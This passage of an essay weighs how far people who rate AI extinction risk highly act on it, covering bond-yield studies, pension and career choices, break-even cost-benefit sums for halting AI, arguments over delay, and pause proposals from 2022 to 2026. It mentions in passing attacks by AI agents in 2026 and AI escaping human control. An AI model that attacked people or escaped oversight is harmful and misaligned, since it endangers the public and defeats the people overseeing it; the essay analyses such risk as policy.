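If investors had taken these releases as a sign that extinction was more likely, yields should have risen. In the standard model, falling yields mean that investors expected less growth or thought an extreme outcome less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that each release would have had to lower expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the reduction in that chance adds up to 2.93 points. Since a probability cannot fall below zero, investors would have had to start with an estimate of at least 2.93% a year,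 or about one in four within a decade. It seems very unlikely that they believed this, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves find the model's assumptions implausible.

Even a rise in yields would not have shown that investors expected extinction. The "extreme outcome" in the model could be extinction or a world so rich that nobody needs savings. A bond that pays out in 2050 is useless to its owner in both cases, so we cannot tell from its price which one investors expect.

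The US government sells ordinary bonds and bonds that protect the buyer from inflation. If both kinds pay out in 2045, extinction in 2040 would make both worthless. A change in the probability of extinction therefore changes both prices in the same proportion and leaves their ratio the same. But for long-term bonds, the ratio did change around the releases. So within the standard model, changing beliefs about extinction or unlimited wealth cannot be the whole explanation.

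Other economists have offered explanations for the falling yields that are consistent with investors expecting more growth. People who buy safe bonds may be saving more because they expect to lose out while AI enriches shareholders. AI may enrich wealthy households that save much of what they gain. Or faster growth may make the government more likely to repay its debts. The cost of insuring against an American default did not clearly change around the releases, which is some evidence against the last explanation. Andrews and Farboodi say their data cannot distinguish between the explanations. They conclude that investors take seriously the possibility that AI will transform the economy, which is a weaker claim than that investors fear extinction.

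Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, gives a further reason for caution. He studied 47 models, including many open ones, which anyone can download and modify. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around releases of closed models, as before, but rose by about the same amount around releases of open ones. Together, the changes roughly cancelled out. The two kinds of model use similar technology, so investors may have been reacting to who would profit from it. Fear of doom would explain their reactions only if they thought open models made doom more likely and closed ones made it less likely. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the forecast date closer and those that pushed it back.

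In the September 2025 abstract of their paper, originally called *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi report that yields fell around AI releases in 2023 and 2024. They interpret this as lower expected growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Their revision adds one release from November 2022 and those of 2025, and moves the Chinese company DeepSeek from the main sample to a separate check. It also places more weight on whether a release was good or bad news about AI progress, and on explanations in which investors expect AI to make the economy grow faster. Both versions report that yields fell, but Andrews and Farboodi are less confident in the later one about what investors were thinking.

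### Pensions, careers and children

Individual cases bear more directly on the original question, because we know what these people believe. Nate Soares told The Atlantic in 2025 that he was not putting money into his retirement account, because he did not expect the world to be around. This fits his stated belief, since someone who gave humanity a 5% chance of surviving until her retirement should save only about 5 of Dorota's 100 units. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave the magazine a more mixed reason. He expected everything to be automated by the time he could use a pension, if people were still around. As with the bond market, we cannot tell from his pension how much of his reason is doom and how much is plenty.

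Both of these people work on AI risk professionally and talked to a reporter about it. People who share their fears but still pay into a pension are less newsworthy, so anecdotes probably exaggerate how often worried people stop saving.

In AI Impacts' survey, about half of the working researchers who replied gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance. This is only indirect evidence about whether such fears affect what researchers do for a living, because AI Impacts invited only people who were still publishing and so missed anyone who had already left the field out of fear. The survey also can't show how many researchers had moved from making AI more capable to making it safer.

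Individual careers are hard to interpret even when people explain them. Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic by resigning, while Hubinger, who agreed with his warning, stayed. A person who believes that AI may kill everyone can reasonably join an AI company to make it safer, or refuse to work for one. A choice that makes sense only if the danger is small would be evidence that she doesn't hold this belief. An example is taking a job that she thinks speeds up the AI race, for the sake of shares she could sell in ten years.

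The risk has an even less clear effect on decisions about having children. Parents who expect a 10% chance of extinction still expect a 90% chance that their child will escape it, and they may think that even a short life would be worth living. Others may have a child sooner because they fear there is little time left. Both groups could truthfully answer, in an online survey about AI and family plans, that AI had not changed whether they wanted children.

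## When an accepted probability justifies a drastic measure

A government might be able to make AI safer, and it can estimate what that would cost. So when someone who accepts the risk calls a measure extreme, we can compare the cost of the measure with the danger she says she believes in. People's pension choices tell us little about which policies they should support, because a single saver cannot make AI safer.

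### The break-even probability

The break-even probability of a measure is the lowest probability of catastrophe at which the measure is worth its cost:

break-even probability = cost / (share of the risk removed × loss)

The loss has to be in the same units as the cost. To express deaths in dollars, American regulators use the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people pay to avoid small risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the current official figure, which the department adjusts for prices and incomes.

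Suppose a measure would cost the United States $1 trillion and remove a fifth of the risk that AI kills everyone. There are about 340 million Americans, so at $14.2 million each the loss would be about $4,800 trillion, without counting anybody abroad or not yet born. A fifth of that is $966 trillion, so the break-even probability is

$1 trillion / $966 trillion ≈ 0.10%

The measure is worth its cost to anyone who puts the risk above about 0.1%. Someone who puts it at 10% but rejects the measure on cost alone is reasoning as if the risk were about 0.1%. Even if the catastrophe is ten years away and they discount future benefits by 7% a year, the break-even probability is only 0.2%.

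For one person, the same deal means paying about $2,900 to cut her chance of dying in an AI catastrophe from 10% to 8%. If she turns it down because of the price, she values her own life at less than $150,000.

### Good reasons to say no

Few people reject a drastic measure on cost alone. The table changes one assumption of the example at a time.

| Assumption | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
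| $1 trillion removes a fifth of the risk | 0.10% |
| It removes only a fiftieth of the risk | 1.0% |
| The measure also adds a one-point chance of a war that kills half of all Americans | 2.6% |
| The measure costs a tenth of national output for ten years | 3.0% |
| It is as likely to add a fifth to the risk as to remove a fifth | Never worth its cost |

A tenth of the country's output for ten years comes to about $29 trillion. A halt might well cost that much if AI were about to make the country much richer. At that price, someone who puts the risk at 2% can reject the halt because of its cost, but someone who puts it at 10% needs another reason to reject it.

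The last row shows the strongest objection, because it doesn't depend on how likely the catastrophe is. If a halt in careful countries would give the lead to a reckless one, then the more dangerous AI is, the worse the halt looks. But an opponent who argues this needs a reason to think the halt would backfire about as often as it would help, because if it is even modestly more likely to help, the break-even probability falls again. With a 55% chance of helping and a 45% chance of backfiring, the halt would remove a fiftieth of the risk on average, and the break-even probability would be 1%.

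A body with the authority to inspect every large data centre in the world might one day serve a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. If such a tyranny would be as bad as extinction, the chance of it can be compared directly with the reduction in risk from AI. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10%, and thinks the measure would cut it by a fifth, should oppose the measure if she sees more than a 2% chance that it ends in tyranny. If she puts the risk at 1%, the threshold falls to 0.2%.

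It also matters which mistakes people could undo. Extinction is irreversible, and Acemoglu and Lensman have shown that it can be best to delay adopting a new technology when its harms cannot be reversed. But a permanent ban or a new international police force may also be hard to get rid of. A pause that lapses after two years unless governments renew it avoids much of that problem, and an opponent who mainly worries about permanence should find it easier to accept.

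### Putting a price on everyone

The official value of a life comes from small risks, often around one in 10,000. US agencies mostly infer it from the extra wages people get for dangerous jobs. Nobody has measured what people would pay to avoid a 10% chance of death, and the amount could not keep rising in proportion to the risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Charles Jones, 2025) values a life at $10 million, which implies that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk. That is already more than a year's output per head, which is about $85,000. To avoid a 10% risk, they would have to pay $1 million, which most people do not have. The $4,800 trillion loss in the example is more than 160 years of American output.

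A fairly large error here would not change the example's conclusion. If people would pay only a tenth of the official rate to escape a large risk, the measure would break even at about 1%. The official value also leaves out much of what extinction would destroy, because when someone dies in a car crash, her children, her town and her language carry on.

Richard Posner, an American federal judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, used a far lower value for a life in his book *Catastrophe* (2004), which dealt with asteroids, abrupt climate change, accidents in particle accelerators and bioterrorism. According to a 2005 review by Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, Posner assumed $50,000 a life because people would pay almost nothing to avoid very unlikely events. He counted six billion people then alive and another six billion in the future, which made human extinction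 a loss of $600 trillion. Even with such a low value per life, he found that costly precautions were worthwhile.

If we value each life at $50,000 and count only Americans, the trillion-dollar measure would break even at a 29% chance of extinction. By coincidence, this is close to the survey figure from Coleman and colleagues, in which the median American said the chance would have to reach 30% before preventing extinction came first. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could then reject the measure on cost. But Posner used the low value because the risks he was considering were tiny, so his reason does not apply to a 10% risk. Wiener adds that economic theory does not support the low value even for tiny risks, and that the public may be mistaken to ignore them. Posner acknowledged this, and chose the figure to show that his conclusion held even on unfavourable assumptions.

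Some people would rather call extinction infinitely bad than estimate how bad it would be. Wiener points out that any catastrophe one can imagine, however improbable, then justifies unlimited effort, which makes it nearly impossible to set priorities. This approach would not settle what to do about AI either, because halting AI development might prevent extinction by AI, while a superintelligent machine might prevent extinction by a virus, so both would have infinite value.

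### What governments should pay

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the same kind of cost-benefit analysis to real proposals. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war) and arrive at a risk of about 1.85% per decade. That gives the average American roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times her chance of dying in a car accident.

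Shulman and Thornley's "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" estimates that its proposals would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation then used, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive. On the assumptions Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

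The argument's weak point is its estimate that the proposals would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine many worlds like ours and claim that the proposals would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, but they have no data on it. If the true figure were below about 0.06 percentage points, the proposals would fail their most cautious test.

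Their argument also supports much less than a halt to AI. Most of the money they propose spending would go on vaccines, protective equipment and a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. They warn that a government which cared overwhelmingly about future generations would accept extreme costs for tiny reductions in risk. It might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from only slightly dangerous technologies. Voters would not put up with this, so Shulman and Thornley want governments to fund only what passes a cost-benefit test, along with whatever citizens are willing to pay for future people. But that test has no upper limit on cost, so a drastic measure could pass it for anyone who puts the risk from AI this decade far above Ord's figure.

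Jones worked out how much of national income to spend on reducing AI risk. In his model, AI poses a one-time 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. He assumes that spending before then could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. He gives no weight to future generations.

On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share is 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and 23.2% if it is 2%. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the best share from 15.8% to 29.5%. Jones compares this with the Covid pandemic, when Americans gave up almost 4% of a year's output when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He admits that few people think 4% was the ideal amount.

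This model also has a break-even probability, which Jones approximates as 0.33%. Below that risk, the first dollar brings too little benefit, so it is best to spend nothing. Because all his inputs are poorly known, he also ran ten million simulations, with the risk anywhere from 0 to 2% and the other inputs varying widely. On average, the best share of output to spend was 8.1%. In 65% of the runs it was worth spending at least 1% of output, and in 33% it was best to spend nothing, usually because the risk was very low and money did little to reduce it.

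The public's figures are of the same order of magnitude. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans what share of global income should go to reducing the risk of extinction from any cause, the median answer was 11%. They thought the world was spending 2%.

Nobody can supply evidence of how much spending on safety reduces the risk. Jones guesses that spending a year's output would remove half of the removable risk, and his results change a good deal with that guess. He also assumes that companies will develop advanced AI, so his calculations are about safety research and not directly about stopping AI development.

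### Growth against survival

In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones did consider whether to go ahead at all. Jones supposed that AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone. How much risk people should take then depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to them, and on whether AI also lengthens their lives.

A simplified version of the calculation shows why. Jones's figures imply that an average American values a year of life at about 4.5 times what she spends in it. Suppose AI made her ten times richer at once. If each doubling of her spending adds as much to her wellbeing as the one before, she should accept a risk of death of up to 34%. If AI made her a hundred times richer, she should accept up to 51%. But if each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the limits are 17% and 18%. Even greater wealth would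 barely raise the limit, because the extra spending would add too little to her wellbeing to justify a much higher risk of losing all of it.

Longer life does not lose its value the way extra wealth does. If AI would double her remaining 40 years, she should accept a risk of up to 50% in both cases. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) similarly summarizes Jones's result as showing that explosive growth is worth the danger only if people go on valuing extra wealth almost as in the first case, or if AI greatly extends their lives.

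Other assumptions give a much stricter answer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, imagines a benevolent planner who discounts the future by 3% a year and expects AI to raise growth to 30%. With a realistic aversion to risk, the planner should develop AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. If nobody can halt development, the planner should give up at least 10% of all consumption every year, forever, to avoid even a 1% risk, the figure the paper uses for Yann LeCun's view.

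Economists can arrive at almost any level of acceptable risk, from a fraction of 1% to 50%, by changing how they value wealth and long life. If someone gives AI a 10% chance of killing everyone and still wants to go ahead, her position is coherent if she expects AI to cure ageing, but much harder to defend if she only expects it to make people richer. In both cases, she has compared AI now with no AI at all. Most proposals would delay the technology, so she would still get its benefits if she lived long enough.

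### What delay costs people alive today

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), makes the most serious case against a long delay. Bostrom's earlier work, which did much to draw attention to existential risk, emphasized the people who might live in the future, but here he considers only those already alive. He argues that because they are all going to die anyway, developing superintelligence is less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for a fatal condition.

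In Bostrom's simplest model, going ahead with advanced AI raises people's life expectancy even if the chance of catastrophe is as high as 97%. For example, someone with 40 years left would gain if a good outcome gave her about 1,400 years, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years is an average of 42 years. Bostrom does not call such a risk acceptable. The model ignores, among other things, that people may value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth, and he adds more realistic models to allow for this.

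A patient can also wait while the surgeon gets better. Let *p* be the risk if companies go ahead now, *d* the amount by which a delay would lower it, and *m* the share of people alive today who would die during the delay. Suppose that if all goes well, everyone still living gets a very long life. Without the delay, a share 1 − *p* of today's people can expect to get it. With the delay, the share is (1 − *m*) × (1 − *p* + *d*). So the delay saves more of them only if

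*d* > *m* × (1 − *p*) / (1 − *m*)

About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, which makes *m* 0.75% for a one-year delay. If the risk is 10%, a year's delay has to bring it down to about 9.3%. It seems reasonable to hope that a year of safety research could do that. A ten-year delay would have to bring it down to about 3%, which is much more to hope for.

The answer also depends on a person's age. A frail woman with a one in ten chance of dying this year would gain from a year's delay only if it removed the entire 10% risk from AI. For a healthy child, almost any reduction in that risk would be enough. Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay further, presumably because the sick and the old have the least time to wait.

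This whole argument depends on AI ending death from ageing and disease almost as soon as it arrives. If it would instead prevent one death in ten, a ten-year delay would result in about 54 million more deaths, after allowing for the 10% chance that the benefits never come. Extinction would kill eight billion people, so the delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk by 0.7 percentage points. Someone who objects to a halt because it would postpone cures should say which cures she expects and when. She cannot easily assume that AI will have stopped everyone ageing by 2035 if she finds it absurd that it could kill everyone by then.

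Delay also leaves people exposed to other dangers that a friendly superintelligence might remove. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that waiting lowers the total risk if the danger from AI is large compared with all the others, and raises it if it is small. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and nuclear war imply an existential risk of about 0.03 percentage points a year, so a year's delay would lower the total risk if it reduced the risk from AI by more than that small amount. McAleese notes that waiting could also make AI itself more dangerous, for example if spare computing power accumulated and allowed a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

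The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's conclusion and calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he has more to gain from a cure for ageing than most people, but in *full speed ahead* he writes that he is afraid of dying in an AI catastrophe before he reaches 65. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *optimal timing for superintelligence* complains that the paper's calculations assume away nearly all the moral and practical problems and that people will quote them anyway to argue for speed. In his online post of the paper, Bostrom acknowledges that he left out important factors, including the effect on humanity's long-term future.

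Under many of the assumptions Bostrom considers, the best course is to develop advanced AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks a badly run pause could do more harm than good, though. Someone who accepts his argument can reject a ten-year halt without treating the danger as remote, because she has weighed the risk of dying from AI against the risk of dying from other causes.

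### When the danger drops out of the comparison

Other people reach the same conclusion without weighing anything. Wiener thinks rare catastrophes are especially easy to mishandle. When villagers overgraze a shared pasture, they see the grass getting thinner and have time to agree on rules. People have no such chance to learn from an asteroid strike. Wiener calls this second kind of problem "the tragedy of the uncommons". CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of his lecture for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, attributes it to habits of thought as well as political forces. These habits can also make people too alarmed. Wiener cites research by Slovic and others which found that people sometimes exaggerate rare and dreaded risks, as they also do when strong feelings make them neglect probability.

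Suppose a senator says there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. When her colleagues propose the trillion-dollar measure, she replies that it would cost 3.5% of national output and put thousands of engineers out of work, and that no responsible government would do it. She may be right about the costs, but she is comparing the measure with an ordinary year in which nothing goes wrong, and leaving out the 10% risk she has just described.

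To find out whether this is what she is doing, her colleagues could ask whether she would say the same if the risk were 0.1%, or 50%. If her speech would not change by a word, the 10% is playing no part in it. A senator with a sound objection about cost would have a price at which she changed her mind. She might say that the same money would remove more of the risk if it went to safety research, or that the true cost is nearer $100 trillion, which at a 10% risk would indeed be too much. (The test does not work on someone who thinks that the measure would backfire, since her objection holds at any probability.)

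Suppose the senator says instead that she will vote for the measure once somebody proves that AI can escape human control. Some dangers can't be proved conclusively until the catastrophe happens. Posner's most exotic example was a particle accelerator that might create a form of matter that would crush the Earth, and there are no past cases of that to study. Wiener thinks we should ask whether the probability of such a catastrophe, multiplied by the damage, justifies the cost of preventing it, rather than whether the risk is "real".

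Waiting for better evidence can still be sensible if she thinks that hardly any of the danger falls in the coming year, or if there is a good chance of learning that the measure would do harm. Otherwise, the expected loss from waiting is larger than the saving. A 10% risk within a decade is about one percentage point a year, so if the measure would start working at once, a year's delay gives up a fifth of a point of risk reduction. At the official value of a life, that is worth about $9.7 trillion, while the most she can save by waiting is $1 trillion. If she does wait, she should be able to name the result she is waiting for and explain why it would arrive before the danger does. She could reasonably ask for evidence that a safety method fails on next year's models, but not for a machine that has already taken over a country.

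Asking for certainty also means never accepting a false alarm. In *Collapse*, the biologist Jared Diamond argued that an alarm sensitive enough to catch real dangers must sometimes go off for nothing. If the senator's 10% is right, there is a 90% chance that humanity would have survived without the measure, and many people will then say the money was wasted. Posner worried that repeated false alarms make the public stop listening. That risk is a reason to save the most drastic measures for dangers whose probability is well above the measure's break-even point.

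The senator may also reject the measure because no government has ever done anything like it. Posner wanted to cancel or change some accelerator experiments, require a catastrophe review for new scientific projects, and limit some civil liberties to stop bioterrorists. All of these proposals sound strange, but someone who reacts only to the strangeness will miss that their burdens differ. Cancelling an experiment affects a few hundred physicists, while restricting civil liberties affects everybody.

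New dangers may well need new policies. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, argue that society has little experience with rare disasters and that its current methods of controlling them are badly designed. Countries have also managed unfamiliar problems before, as when they agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although a well-known theory of collective action implied that they would not.

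Describing a measure by what it does makes it easier to compare with a familiar policy that does the same thing. Aviation authorities ground every aircraft of a type after a crash they cannot explain, at great expense to airlines that have done nothing wrong, and few people call that extreme. If the senator accepts this but rejects a temporary stop to AI training, she should be able to point to a difference, and there are some good ones. An airline can use other aircraft in the meantime, while an AI company may have no other product. Investigators also know how to find a faulty part, but nobody yet knows how to certify that a superintelligent machine is safe, so the stop might never end.

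Unfamiliarity does give her one sound reason for caution, since nobody knows the side effects. Wiener's example is an attempt to deflect an asteroid that instead breaks it into several pieces, each still heading for Earth. He thinks people who worry about neglected catastrophes should not neglect the ones their own remedies might cause. A senator who fears this would ask who will do the inspections, what happens when a country refuses them, and whether the law expires.

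## How proposals to halt or slow AI were judged from 2022 to 2026

If people reject drastic measures because the danger seems remote, similar measures should seem less extreme to them once the danger seems closer. The years from 2022 to 2026 are a rough test of this. In 2022, hardly anyone in politics talked about halting AI development. By September 2026, a US senator had proposed a ban on superintelligence, and the heads of two leading AI companies had said they were willing to slow down.

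### Worried people who dismissed a slowdown

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace complained that even people who feared extinction from AI mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it down. In her caricature, they spend fifteen years trying to design a godlike machine of perfect goodness, and give up because it is too hard. When someone suggests stopping people from building dangerous machines instead, they reply that it would be delusional to expect so many people to coordinate. Grace compares them to a friend who says she wants to go to the beach but keeps raising obstacles, such as a jacket that needs washing.

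People who accepted the risk from AI had some serious reasons against a slowdown. A slowdown in careful countries might let reckless ones win, it might gain only a few years, and it might antagonise AI researchers whose goodwill they needed. Other reasons had less to do with whether a slowdown would work. Some people hoped AI would arrive in time to save them from old age, and some disliked siding with Luddites. Others heard "slow down AI" and thought of sabotage or terrorism, though it could also mean persuading companies to agree on when to pause.

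These people took the danger seriously enough to work on it, so its seeming remote is unlikely to be the only reason for their attitude. It may have played a part, since Carlsmith, who moved in the same circles, said the danger did not feel real to him. But most of the reasons on Grace's list are strategic or social.

Grace also argued that restraint would not be radical. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Scientists in many countries have barely pursued human cloning, even though those countries have no explicit agreement to restrict it. AI may be harder to restrain, though, because nobody had invested hundreds of billions of dollars in cloning.

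She used simple games to question the fear of losing a race. Suppose each of two players can build AI at a cost of one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. If AI is safe, each does better by building, whatever the other does. Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a probability *p* that both players lose ten units in a catastrophe. A player who builds alone can then expect

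9 − 20*p*

This beats the zero she gets if nobody builds, but only when *p* is below 45%. If her rival is building, she can expect −1 − 10*p* if she joins in and −10 if she stays out, so joining is better when *p* is below 90%. Grace's example uses a risk of 50%, at which each player does best by doing whatever the other does.

With these payoffs, racing is still the better choice at a 10% risk. But they count extinction as a loss of only ten units, which Grace acknowledges is far too low. If each player instead loses 100 units in a catastrophe, building alone is worthwhile only when the risk is below about 8%, while the 90% limit stays the same. Someone who believes the risk is 10% would then prefer that nobody build AI, but would still join a race she could not stop. Having rivals therefore gives her a reason to seek an agreement with them.

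Grace thought people were often "already intellectually convinced but haven't integrated that into their behavior", and that it wouldn't be hard to help them organise. She had found it easy to discuss the danger with strangers, including a make-up artist who gave her a long rant about it. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, whom she quotes, was more pessimistic. He expected attempts to slow AI through regulation to fail, because politicians, voters and businesses all like new technology. He also expected such attempts to make AI researchers see people worried about safety as enemies. Grace only tentatively favoured slowing AI down, and mainly wanted people to think about it.

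### The spring of 2023

Three months later, the idea made front-page news. In the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which had 31,810 signatures, researchers and executives asked all AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the companies did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They warned of losing control of civilization but did not mention extinction.

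The proposed pause was narrow. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and that companies could go on selling existing systems. Elon Musk backed the pause (Fox News, *White House responds to concerns about AI development*) but launched xAI a few months later, which suggests that signing a letter is weak evidence of what someone will do.

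Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an essay for TIME, he argued that making a superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years. He wanted to stop all large training runs indefinitely and worldwide, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Under his proposal, governments would track every specialised chip sold and limit the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, lowering the limit over time. If a country outside the agreement built a large computing centre, the others should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted allied nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear war.

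A year earlier he had been much less interested in a halt. Grace quotes him as writing in 2022 that if the most careful companies backed off, another would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He had allowed that stopping progress worldwide would change this, so his TIME article didn't contradict his earlier view, but he now thought a worldwide halt was worth demanding. He wrote that he felt "a tiny flash of hope" when friends told him that people outside the industry, on first hearing of the danger, said maybe nobody should build such a machine.

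Yudkowsky was already close to certain of doom in 2022, so a higher estimate of the risk can hardly explain the change. Learning that other people might support a halt seems to have changed his mind.

The day after the essay appeared, Peter Doocy of Fox News raised it at a White House briefing (official transcript: *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). He first asked whether the government would regulate AI, and Jean-Pierre mentioned a set of principles from the previous October and a "comprehensive process". He then quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. Jean-Pierre and others in the room laughed.

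Doocy asked, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Jean-Pierre mentioned the comprehensive process for the third of five times. The next reporter apologised for raising "a little more serious topic", the detention of an American journalist in Russia.

The laughter made headlines, including Asher's *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (2023). It suggests that an official could laugh at the subject in public without expecting to look negligent. It does not show what the government thought about the danger, because Doocy had phrased his question as a joke and press secretaries avoid committing themselves.

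Two months after the briefing, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, although none of them had signed the pause letter. The statement named the danger but proposed no policy, so people who wanted to halt AI and people building it could both agree with it.

### Rejecting the danger or the remedy

Critics who thought the danger negligible, such as LeCun, had reason to oppose a pause, since in their view it would have drawbacks and prevent nothing. Their opposition therefore does not show a gap between belief and action. People who accepted the danger and still opposed the measure are more informative. Some of them explained why in comments on an Effective Altruism Forum post that quoted much of the essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* and shared its title.

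One commenter, who called himself "genuinely frightened" of advanced AI, supported international treaties but thought that bombing Chinese data centres would be suicidal. He wrote that risking nuclear war made sense for someone who was 99% sure of doom, as he took Yudkowsky to be, but that the plan was "absolutely insane" for someone who, like him, put the risk below 20%. His opposition depended on his estimate of the risk, so he was taking the danger into account.

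Another reader thought the proposal would fail and alienate people who cared about safety but still wanted to use AI. A third reader shared Posner's worry about false alarms.

Defenders replied that Yudkowsky was describing how to enforce a treaty, and that governments would try diplomacy and sanctions before force. One commenter pointed out that Israel had bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Another answered that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons.

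One reader sent the essay to four friends who did not work on AI. One of them found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but trusted the experts who thought it possible and favoured a drastic slowdown. Another wanted safeguards but found the essay overwrought. This is weak evidence, but it fits Grace's impression that people outside the field were easier to persuade than those inside it.

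### From a petition to a bill

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published another statement. Its signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely, and strong public support. By August 2026 it had 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the pause letter. Because superintelligence does not exist yet, the signatories were not asking for a halt to the models that companies were about to train, even though a prohibition sounds more drastic than a six-month pause.

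The attacks by AI agents and the employees' letter both came in the summer of 2026. The companies also stopped some work on their own. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks, and the Associated Press reported in September that the company had paused training its latest models.

These pauses weaken the claim that no company would ever stop alone, but OpenAI was responding to faults in its own systems and planned to resume.

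On 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Of these, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Eleven days later, the heads of two leading AI companies told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down and asked governments to agree on safety rules, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

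Earlier that day, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban any AI that exceeds human abilities in most areas or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause the development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, and ban the use of AI to build better AI. Casar promised that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT".

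Some employees of AI companies supported the bill. In the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, says an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current course.

The four proposals differ in what they would stop, for how long and by what means.

| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | Enforcement |
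|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Agreement between companies, or a government moratorium |
| Yudkowsky's essay, March 2023 | All large training runs | Indefinitely | Chip tracking, limits on computing power and, if necessary, airstrikes |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Not specified |
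| Sanders and Casar's bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence, and for a time other advanced AI | Permanently for superintelligence, and until new rules exist for the rest | Up to 20 years in prison and the closure of companies, with treaties and export controls abroad |

The day before Sanders and Casar presented their bill, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution". In the same speech he said he would encourage superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* points out that he seems not to have known what the word means to AI researchers. He liked it as a name for AI because he thought "artificial" made intelligence sound fake.

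Milder measures won wider support. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions a June executive order that lets companies voluntarily show new models to the government before release. One bill from a Democrat and a Republican would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful models, and another would require independent audits. On 29 September, Trump and executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally non-binding White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

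### AI in the November elections

Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November and that opposition to AI data centres helped them in important races. In an exit poll cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision. In The Argument's poll five months earlier, only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

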